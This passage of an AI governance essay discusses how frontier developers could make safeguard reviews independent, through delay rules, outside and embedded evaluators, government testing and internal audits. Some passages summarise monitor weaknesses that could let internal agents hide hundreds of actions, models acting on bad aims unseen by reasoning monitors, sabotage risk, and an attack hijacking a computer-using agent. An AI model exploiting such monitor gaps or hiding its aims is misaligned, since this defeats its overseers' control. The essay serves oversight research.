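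To prevent the "filibuster" that OpenAI fears, the company can give reviewers a deadline, counted from the day they receive the final model and all the data. If the reviewers miss it, the question should go to the board committee, and the launch should wait until the committee replies.

### The last word

Executives know more than reviewers about what a release is worth. They hear from hospitals that want the new model and customers who will leave without it, and somebody has to weigh those benefits against the risk. Reviewers may also be too cautious if they expect to be blamed for a disaster but not for blocking a useful product. And the power to block a launch can be so drastic that reviewers hesitate to use it. A reviewer who is 70% sure of a flaw might readily write a critical memo but let the model through if the only alternative were to cancel a year's work.

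The case for a veto rests on the pressures described in earlier sections. An executive who wants to launch will usually find reasons to put in a memo, and the board may accept them if the memo is well written. thezvi argues for many veto points at different levels, and would add the board and members of the technical staff to the senior leaders named in OpenAI's guidelines for training. More vetoes make it more likely that somebody stops a dangerous model, but they also block more safe ones. If five people hold a veto and each independently misjudges one safe release in ten, they will block 41% of safe releases.

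Reviewers can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be worth heeding if their mistakes cost little, which is more likely when an objection delays a release than when it cancels it. Suppose reviewers object to ten releases, each worth $200 million to the company, and are right about only one, which would have done $1 billion of expected harm. If every objection is final, the company gives up nine good releases worth $1.8 billion to avoid one with a net cost of $800 million. If every objection instead causes a month's delay that costs $20 million, the ten delays together cost $200 million, and the company can still repair or drop the dangerous release.

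An objection from the reviewers should stop the launch for a fixed period, such as 20 working days. During that time the company can strengthen the safeguards, run a test that would settle the disagreement, or ask for an outside opinion. If the reviewers still object after that, only the board committee should be able to approve the launch. It should give its reasons in writing, and any director who works on the product should not vote. The chief executive can argue for the launch but cannot approve it alone.

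This would cost more than OpenAI's present arrangement, and a rival might launch in the meantime. The directors might also side with the chief executive, but they would have to do so in their own names and with knowledge of the objection.

The delay should apply only to launching a model or loosening a safeguard. Any senior executive or the head of the review team should be able to restrict or withdraw a model immediately and explain the decision afterwards.

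## Bringing in outside reviewers

The executive who wants a launch cannot promote, transfer or dismiss an outside reviewer, a degree of independence that a company cannot fully guarantee its own staff. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer tests the model, judges the company's argument that its safeguards are good enough, or works inside the company temporarily as an embedded evaluator.

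### Testing, judging and working inside

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, these organisations measured how well the model could plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and evade oversight, and some also tested it without its safeguards. Such tests give executives some measurements that the launch team did not produce, but the company still judges for itself whether the safeguards are adequate. Testers may report that three attacks in 200 got past a filter, for example, and never learn whether the company considered that acceptable.

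An outsider who judges the argument can challenge that step too. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and alter, so the company could not withdraw it later. OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether an attacker who did the same could reach the High level. It asked outsiders to criticise this method because few organisations had the resources to repeat the experiments. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is the company's own account, but it shows that outsiders can criticise a safety argument before a release, while their advice can still make a difference.

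Testers and critics both depend on what the company gives them. An embedded evaluator can notice a test that nobody mentioned and ask the engineer who ran it. But after months in an office with the people under review, the evaluator may come to share their hopes.

In all three cases the company still makes the decision. Its executives learn more from outside advice about the harm a release could do to other people, but they do not bear any more of that harm themselves.

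### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if a safety researcher who had only that version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it.

A model counts as highly capable once it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. This means that AI capabilities improve at least twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and that automation is a plausible cause.

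The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that a report is significantly redacted. Anthropic reserves the finding about the model for itself and does not say who makes it.

That finding became an open question in November 2026, when METR published the results of eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the difference (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the dramatic acceleration threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

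Her reading is open to dispute because METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic's rule compares the present with the fastest earlier period. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder and former RSO, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's staff could therefore state their views publicly, but only Anthropic could make the finding that triggers a mandatory review.

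The LTBT's power to request a review offers a way round this problem. However, Anthropic allows such a review to be public or private without saying who chooses, and outsiders would learn nothing from a private one.

Anthropic's requirements for reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI developers continuing to work with them. The word "entirely" makes this rule weak, since a firm that earned 90% of its income from developers could pass. Requiring the LTBT's approval also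 makes it harder for executives to pick a friendly reviewer.

The timing is weaker, because reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The company hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

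Outside reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. They must also state whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted material is relevant to a disagreement. Other developers should adopt this last rule because it lets readers know when a dispute involves text they cannot see.

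### What completed reviews changed

The best documented outside review is METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations Anthropic might take on later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the full report, a draft of the internal critics' review, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on how well Claude Opus 4 could work by itself. They also interviewed staff, asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and had Anthropic fill in a checklist of the assumptions behind the report's argument.

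Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might act on bad aims almost by instinct, without stating them in the written reasoning that monitors read. METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. The drop understates how many issues Anthropic addressed, because some of the remaining ones were new. Anthropic also published more about how its models differed, after METR pointed out that this redacted information mattered to the conclusion.

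The review clearly improved the report, but it is less clear whether it improved a safeguard. Customers had been using Opus 4 for five months by the time the review appeared. METR also relied heavily on Anthropic's answers and could not publish the completed checklist. A checklist works well with a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but a dishonest company could give false answers.

METR has reviewed parts of three more reports since then, as its METR list of publications shows.

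| Anthropic document | Published | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 October 2025 | Same day |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| Risk Report, section on automated research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
| Risk Report, section on misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
| Risk Report, section on automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

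The last review came out 83 days after the report, which described the situation in mid-July. Anthropic may publish a new Risk Report every three months, so at that pace reviewers would finish one report just as the next arrived. METR did not necessarily miss a deadline, because the 30-day period starts when reviewers receive the report and there is no sign that the mandatory rules applied here. But 30 days looks optimistic for this kind of work.

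Anthropic kept revising its reports during the reviews. METR (2026) assessed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to become similar to the later one. METR (2026) also published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research. Such exchanges can improve a document, but both versions of the review need to stay public, as they did here, for readers to tell whether the company answered an objection or the reviewer dropped it.

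The same section shows a gap in Anthropic's rules. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the section had no redactions to assess but relied substantially on evidence that was never in the report, such as a staff survey and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other projects. Anthropic's trigger for mandatory review concerns information that redactions remove, so if a company leaves evidence out from the start, its report could be impossible to check and still not count as redacted.

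### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the company pledged to let independent evaluators work inside it with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in mid-October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

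Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This may be more useful to a safeguards reviewer than the computers, since engineers know things that no document request would uncover.

NDTV describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights but much broader access than evaluators in the lower tiers.

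SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 Risk Report. In that chapter, Anthropic disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at 133 million and describes the lapse as the most serious item in the report. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, but SecureBio would need the company's permission to say that the explanation was inadequate. A review on those terms does not seem to meet Anthropic's own rules for mandatory reviews.

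Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the examiners whom supervisors station in large banks. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, uses the same comparison to criticize the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the reading. His point is fair if the six try to cover everything. They could do much more by picking one decision a month and following it from the first test log to the final approval.

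It is too early to judge the results. METR's November report on the pace of research was a separate project, but it shows that even when a reviewer has generous access, readers may be unable to check its conclusions. Infobae reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR acknowledged the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, perhaps rightly, on the grounds that they protected trade secrets and avoided showing other developers how to go faster.

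### Four assessors at OpenAI

Before the pledges, OpenAI held a trial run from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers were not allowed to disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

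Two researchers found serious flaws in three weeks, which is good evidence that embedding reviewers works for finding problems. The terms of the arrangement made it much less useful for informing outsiders.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and it presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord that it had signed in September. thezvi sets out what each will do:

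- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. A second project, on monitoring, depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave.
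- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on what the training rewarded and one on testing, internal use and whether monitors could detect subversion. The table compares its terms with METR's at Anthropic.

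| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and monitoring records |
| Staff contact | Company encourages staff to share | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
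| What the company may withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Anything it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

OpenAI may redact confidential evidence behind a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

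Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. If Apollo has access to the logs, it can check the claim and publish it. If not, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the claim, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule makes sense because a casual remark can be wrong and a published error could do real damage. But it gives OpenAI the most control over the facts that Apollo can't check against records.

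Critics object most strongly to the limits on reviewers' access to employees and their messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the staff messaging system. She values interviews because employees can tell reviewers what the reviewers have missed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessment team. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the terms it describes largely match Apollo's.

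OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. That answers part of the objection, but an employee worried about a colleague's work might not want the company to know about the meeting, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

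The most important objection for a safeguard adequacy review is thezvi's point that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors may find that a monitor is weak, but nobody has asked them to find out whether the Safety Advisory Group knew this when it recommended a release. Transluce comes closest to checking this, since it and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 that will include information on how test results affect release decisions.

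These are useful investigations by capable organisations, and no law required OpenAI to invite all of them. The investigations still fall well short of what Altman promised. Anthropic's terms with METR come closer, but its terms with SecureBio do not.

### How outsiders become dependent

Payment is the most familiar of at least four ways an outside reviewer can lose independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result. METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation from AI companies, but it uses access and tokens (units of model use) that they provide, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

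Access is a less obvious tie, because a reviewer who takes no money from the company still needs its permission to work. On METR's list of model evaluations, every evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model was a partnership with the developer. The three that METR did without any company involvement were all of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. An organisation that exists to examine unreleased models would struggle to do its work if the developers of the most capable ones shut it out.

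The prospect of more access can influence a reviewer even if the company makes no threats. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after its current review, NDTV reports. Transluce's follow-up review at OpenAI will have broader access than its first. Both arrangements are reasonable ways to build trust with a new partner, but they also mean that the reviewer writes its first report while the company is deciding what to offer next.

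Careers and ownership create further ties. Reviewers and developers draw on the same small group of specialists, so today's assessor may want a job at the company next year. Such moves happen even at the most senior level, as when Tino Cuéllar went from Anthropic's trust to its staff. A developer may also try to buy the reviewing organisation. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, but Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is reassuring, but founders of other assessors will still know that a good relationship with a client could lead to a lucrative sale.

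Large suppliers can also lack independence. Anthropic is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. If Faculty tested safeguards that Accenture had helped build, Accenture would in effect be reviewing its own work.

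METR's record is evidence against the most pessimistic view of outside review. It has published disagreements with Anthropic, reported weaknesses at both companies, and released an unwelcome estimate of how fast Anthropic is accelerating as the company was preparing to go public. But readers see only what reviewers publish, so they couldn't tell if a reviewer had softened an objection to protect a relationship.

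Developers, for their part, fear that embedded staff could carry secrets to a rival, CNA reports. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer that insists on company-owned computers and background checks is therefore not necessarily hiding anything. Protecting secrets seems a weaker reason for choosing which employees an assessor may talk to, because those employees already know the secrets and the assessor has already promised to keep them.

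### Loosening the ties

| Remedy | Fees | Access | Future work | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations instead of fees | Removes the tie | No effect | Weakens it | No effect |
| Pooled fund | Mostly removes it | No effect | Weakens it | No effect |
| Assignment by a third party | No effect alone | No effect | Mostly removes it | No effect |
| Government institute | Removes it | No effect if testing is voluntary | Weakens it | No effect |
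| Guaranteed access for a fixed term | No effect | Weakens it | Weakens it | No effect |
| Waiting period before changing jobs | No effect | No effect | No effect | Weakens it |

Donations have worked well for METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But donors' priorities change, and some donors may hold shares in AI developers. Few organisations could raise that much, so a system that relied on donations would have very few reviewers.

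A pooled fund could support more outside reviewers. If five developers each promised $20 million a year for five years, a board that none of them controlled could use the $100 million a year to pay reviewers. A developer that disliked a report could not cut that reviewer's fee, and if it broke its promise and stopped paying, the fund would lose only a fifth of its income. The developers would still share an interest in lenient reviews, so they should have no say in who sits on the board or which reviewers it hires.

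If a third party assigned the reviewers, they would have less reason to please the developer in the hope of being chosen again. The Gujarat experiment combined this kind of assignment with central payment, and its auditors became much more truthful. Random assignment would be harder here because reviewers are so scarce. A lottery among all reviewers might send a biologist to examine hacking tools, and if only three organisations could judge a cyber case, each would often return to the same developer. The third party could instead draw lots among organisations qualified in the subject, and avoid sending the same one to a developer twice in a row.

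Outside reviewers depend on the developer for access, no matter who pays or chooses them. A developer could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing a reviewer access for two or three years and agreeing not to end it early without the board's approval. A reviewer such as METR could then publish a harsh report in the first year and still have access in the second.

### Testing by governments

Government institutes avoid the problem of fees because taxpayers fund them. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, which between them have tested its safeguards against biological misuse and the security of its products.

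One of these exercises shows how much a skilled government tester can add. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two new vulnerabilities. Its experts first thought that OpenAI's protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. After more work, they combined them with a technique for taking control of the agent, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

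CAISI had early access to the product, but it attacked the released version, so customers were already exposed. The exercise also focused more on ordinary security than on catastrophic harm. Still, it is a rare case in which outsiders found a flaw the builders had missed and the developer publicly acknowledged it.

Besides having money, governments do not need the developer's business to survive, and their experts may know things about real attackers that no company or charity does. But a developer that agreed to testing voluntarily can withdraw, so government institutes depend on it for access, much as METR does. Ministers may also want a national company to succeed, and FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts. An institute may also keep its results secret for good reasons, which leaves the public no better informed.

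Government institutes mostly test safeguards. An institute can establish that an attack works half the time without having any say in whether the company should release the product anyway. Its testing is therefore most useful when someone else, such as the board committee, has to read the result before the launch and respond to it in writing.

### Arranging access before a dispute

A company should sign agreements with outside reviewers long before it needs them. Anthropic took about a month after its September pledge to bring a team into its offices, and OpenAI took 65 days to sign its four agreements. If a company has 20 working days to resolve its own reviewers' objections to a launch, negotiations over redactions could use up the whole period.

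The contract should therefore let the reviewers speak to any employee in private, publish their conclusions by a fixed date, and state what they were not allowed to see. METR proposed much the same terms the day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. When reporting test results, the reviewers should also disclose which version they tested, with what tools and for how long, as OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends.

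Not every release needs all three kinds of outsider. Independent testing makes sense for any model near a danger threshold. A company should pay for an outside judgement of its whole argument when the safeguards are new, when a result falls close to the pass mark, or when its own reviewers disagree. It should also do this occasionally when its reviewers agree. Embedded evaluators are most useful at large developers, where the important evidence is scattered among thousands of documents and conversations.

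A small developer will probably have to start with a single outside critic, whose report should reach the board before the launch.

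## Checking whether the review was independent

A board can check whether its reviewers were independent by examining the records of past reviews or testing the reviewers on cases with known answers. Results alone are not enough, because a company can approve weak safeguards for years before anything goes wrong. Outsiders can make the same checks only if the company shares its files with them or the law requires it to.

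### The records to ask for

An auditor should ask for five kinds of records on every review from the past two or three years, including reviews of models the company never released. A suspicious pattern in any of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Record | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft of the finding, with dates and comments | The verdict became milder | Engineers repaired the flaw, or the reviewers had misread a test |
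| Hours and computing time that reviewers requested and received | They got far less than they asked for | The release differed little from a model they had already tested |
| Findings sent back to the launch team, and the response to each | The team closed findings without changing anything | The findings were trivial or wrong |
| Objections and overrides | No objection in years, or an override after nearly every one | The safeguards were good, or the reviewers objected too easily |
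| Reviewers' pay and posts for three years after each review | Those who objected did worse than those who approved | Some of them were weaker at other parts of the job |

An auditor who has the drafts can set aside every verdict change that followed a repair, a new test or a corrected fact, and check whether the remaining verdicts became milder or harsher. Suppose 12 verdicts changed for no such reason and ten of them became milder. If changes were equally likely in either direction, ten or more out of 12 would become milder only about 2% of the time. That does not show who influenced the reviewers, but it is a good reason to interview them and read the comments on the drafts.

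The number of hours reviewers received shows whether a thorough review was possible, though not how they used the time. The most useful comparison is between launches at the same company. If reviewers received 90% of the hours they requested for minor updates but 40% for the releases that executives most wanted, the launch dates probably determined how long the reviews took. The auditor should also ask the reviewers whether they requested as many hours as they needed, since people who expect a refusal ask for less.

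The auditor should follow a few of the most serious findings from the reviewers' first note until they were closed, and see whether a safeguard changed. This is a better measure of independence than the number of findings, because ten complaints about wording are easier to write than one about a filter that doesn't work. The auditor should also check who closed each finding. If the launch team can mark findings as resolved without the reviewers' agreement, a long list of resolved findings is little evidence that the review was independent.

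An auditor can interpret the number of overrides only by comparing it with the number of objections. If reviewers objected to six of 20 releases and executives overrode none of the objections, the reviewers were willing to speak and had some influence. If executives overrode all six, that suggests the reviewers were willing to speak but had no influence. The auditor should also compare launch dates with the dates of the findings, because a company that launched before its reviewers had finished may have recorded no override.

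There will usually be too few cases to test statistically whether objecting to a launch hurts reviewers' careers. Suppose that six of a company's 12 reviewers have objected to a launch and six never have, and that within three years one of the objectors and four of the others are promoted. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 12% of the time. The auditor therefore has to read individual cases and check who wrote each appraisal and whether its criticisms predate the objection. The auditor should also interview former reviewers, because those who suffered most may have left, and look for lenient reviewers who later moved to well-paid jobs under the executive whose product they had approved.

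### Twenty approvals in a row

Reviewers who have never objected are the hardest to judge. Their company may have excellent safeguards, or they may approve everything.

Suppose 10% of the safeguards reports that reach a reviewer are inadequate. A strict reviewer catches 80% of the inadequate reports, a lenient reviewer catches 20%, and neither ever rejects a sound one. The strict reviewer then approves 92% of all reports and has a 19% chance (0.92^20) of approving 20 in a row. The lenient reviewer approves 98% and has a 67% chance of doing the same.

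A board that initially thought the two kinds of reviewer equally likely should now put the chance that it has the lenient kind at 78%, or 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.19). The unbroken record is only moderate evidence that the reviewer is lenient, and it would take two years to accumulate at ten releases a year.

The result depends heavily on what share of reports are inadequate. If only 2% are, because the engineers are careful, the chance that the reviewer is lenient is just 56% after 20 approvals. The board's starting opinion also matters. If it had good reason to be 90% sure that the reviewer was strict, it would still be 72% sure after 20 approvals (with 10% of reports inadequate).

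Real reviewers sometimes reject sound reports. If both kinds of reviewer wrongly reject 5% of them, the 78% hardly changes, but a rejection no longer proves that the reviewer found a flaw. Someone who rejected one report in ten at random would have about the same approval rate as the strict reviewer without noticing any flaws.

The calculation should use the reviewer's first verdict on each report. A reviewer who sends a report back three times and approves the fourth version has done the job well, but a list of final decisions would record only another approval.

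### Planting flaws

A board learns more about a reviewer from five reports with a serious planted flaw than from 20 ordinary ones, because it knows the reviewer should reject all five. The table shows the chances for the same two reviewers.

| Flawed reports caught, out of five | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 74% | 0.7% |
| Two or three | 26% | 26% |
| None or one | 0.7% | 74% |

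If a reviewer catches at least four of the five flaws, a board that started from even odds can be 99% sure that the reviewer is strict. About a quarter of the time the result falls in the middle, and the board will need more cases. The board should also include some sound reports, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all five flaws.

The easiest way to prepare the test is to alter reports from earlier releases. An auditor might delete the log of a failed run, describe tests of one version of a filter as tests of another, or change the date a pass mark was set so that it falls after the results. The reviewers should not have worked on the original release, because they may remember what the report said.

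This kind of test shows whether reviewers can find a flaw, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would report one under pressure, because it uses an old model that nobody is waiting to launch. A reviewer who catches four out of five flaws in the test might still make excuses for a real one when a $200 million release depends on the answer. So a bad score is strong evidence that the review is weak, while a good score mainly rules out incompetence and carelessness.

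An auditor could test reviewers under more realistic conditions by planting a flaw in the report on a model that is about to launch. If reviewers caught 80% of the flaws in old reports but only 40% in current ones, pressure to launch would be a likely reason. However, planting errors in a live safety document is dangerous. The auditor would have to keep a sealed list of them and correct them before executives read the report, and even then reviewers might spend time on a planted flaw and miss a real one. For most companies, old reports are the better choice.

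### Who should do the checking

Internal audit, the third line in the three lines model, is the natural group to collect these records and run the tests, because it reports to the board, not to executives. Schuett explains that boards need internal audit because most directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. In a safeguard adequacy review, the chief risk officer might tell the board that the residual risk is acceptable, and the auditor might add that the reviewers asked for 150 hours and got 40.

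Schuett suggests that auditors at AI developers could also examine how the company chooses which dangerous abilities to test for. They could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge interpretations that seem slanted. By attending meetings and interviewing staff, they could find out whether people follow the company's safety framework in substance or only in form.

He would also have internal audit take complaints from whistleblowers. If a research lead threatens to fire an engineer for saying a model is dangerous, the engineer could go to someone who does not work for that lead and can tell the board. The information would stay inside the company, which matters when the details could help an attacker. A reviewer under pressure to soften a finding could use the same route.

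Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three levels that auditors can examine: the model itself, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), and the company's governance, which includes release decisions and controls on overrides. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive. They also rate the results of these audits as staying valid longest, because committees change more slowly than models or the attacks used against them.

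Checking the reviewers' independence is mostly a governance audit, so even a fairly small developer could afford it. But an auditor who looks only at governance may confirm that a review took place and miss that its tests were too easy. Gomez and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest combining the levels of audit, which costs more. In one arrangement they describe, the head of audit works inside the company and outside specialists do the technical work.

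Deciding how often to audit is also difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models are released about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover about three past releases. Annual audits are frequent enough to reveal a pattern over several years, but too slow to help with the next launch. Gomez and colleagues also discuss quarterly audits and short reviews on special request. After an override, for example, the board could request a short review instead of waiting for the annual audit.

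Besides the risk of capture by senior managers, a company should expect trouble finding auditors, because few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. A board can also suffer from "assurance fatigue" if compliance staff, auditors and outside testers each send it separate reports in different terms. He suggests they share definitions and, where it makes sense, write a single report.

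### Which developers have internal audit

Schuett wrote that, based on public information up to 2024, none of the frontier AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function. He had earlier found that big technology companies generally have one, citing filings by Microsoft and Alphabet. Both findings may be right, since Alphabet's auditors, for instance, may never have examined how Google DeepMind judged its safeguards.

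In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what the developers' frameworks promised. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that Meta and xAI did not mention internal or external audits. OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned audits of their security controls, which protect a model from theft. Such an audit does not show whether reviewers felt free to object to a launch.

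Several of these frameworks have changed since. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 commits the company to continuing legal and compliance reviews and to assessing the framework at least once a year, based on factors chosen by its legal department. The framework does not name an internal audit function. Lawyers can check whether the company has kept its rules, but their usual job is to protect the company, and OpenAI does not promise that they will report their findings to the board.

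Microsoft is the clearest exception among the developers discussed here, because its framework makes the AI governance programme subject to internal audit. Microsoft has not described what the auditors look at, so it is unknown whether they examine individual release decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have internal auditors because both have been preparing to list their shares, and Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies. Auditors hired for a listing would probably start with the accounts, since the profession has traditionally focused on finance. The board would have to add safeguard reviews to the auditors' annual plan and hire people who can understand them.

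### Anthropic's yearly compliance review

Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that about once a year it will commission a third party to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

Such a reviewer could check whether the internal critics' comments reached the chief executive and the RSO before they approved a Risk Report. It could also check whether the board and the LTBT received the papers afterwards, and whether at least 200 employees saw the unredacted report.

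The compliance reviewer would check whether Anthropic followed the required steps, not whether its decision was right. Suppose Anthropic states in a Risk Report that skilled testers needed 60 hours to get past a filter, and an internal critic replies that the testers were not skilled. The chief executive and the RSO read the comment, disagree without giving a reason, and approve the report. Even if the critic was correct, the compliance reviewer would have nothing to report, because Anthropic followed every step.

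Keeping the review narrow has advantages. Procedural questions have fairly clear answers, and more firms can answer them than can judge an argument about biological weapons. The reviewer also needs less access to dangerous details. A narrow review might well have caught the lapses that Anthropic itself found in 2024, such as the late round of tests.

Anthropic's current policy gives a compliance reviewer less to check than it could. For example, it requires the executives to share their decision "promptly" but doesn't specify a number of days. It doesn't promise to publish the compliance review, and its conflict-of-interest tests for outside reviewers of Risk Reports don't apply to the compliance reviewer. Anthropic also promises a regular internal review of how it implements the policy, but doesn't say who does it.

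The compliance review would be much more useful if the reviewer counted how many serious criticisms the internal critics made, how many led to a change in the safeguards, and how many the executives rejected without a written answer. These are facts about procedure, so they fit the review's present scope, and they would let the board judge for itself whether the criticism had any effect.

### What laws and official agreements require

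None of the laws and agreements below clearly requires a developer to keep its reviewers separate from its launch team. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, and Illinois has the strictest rules on outside auditors.

| | Status | Inside the company | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, though the law behind it is binding | Separate roles for oversight and assurance | Only where appropriate |
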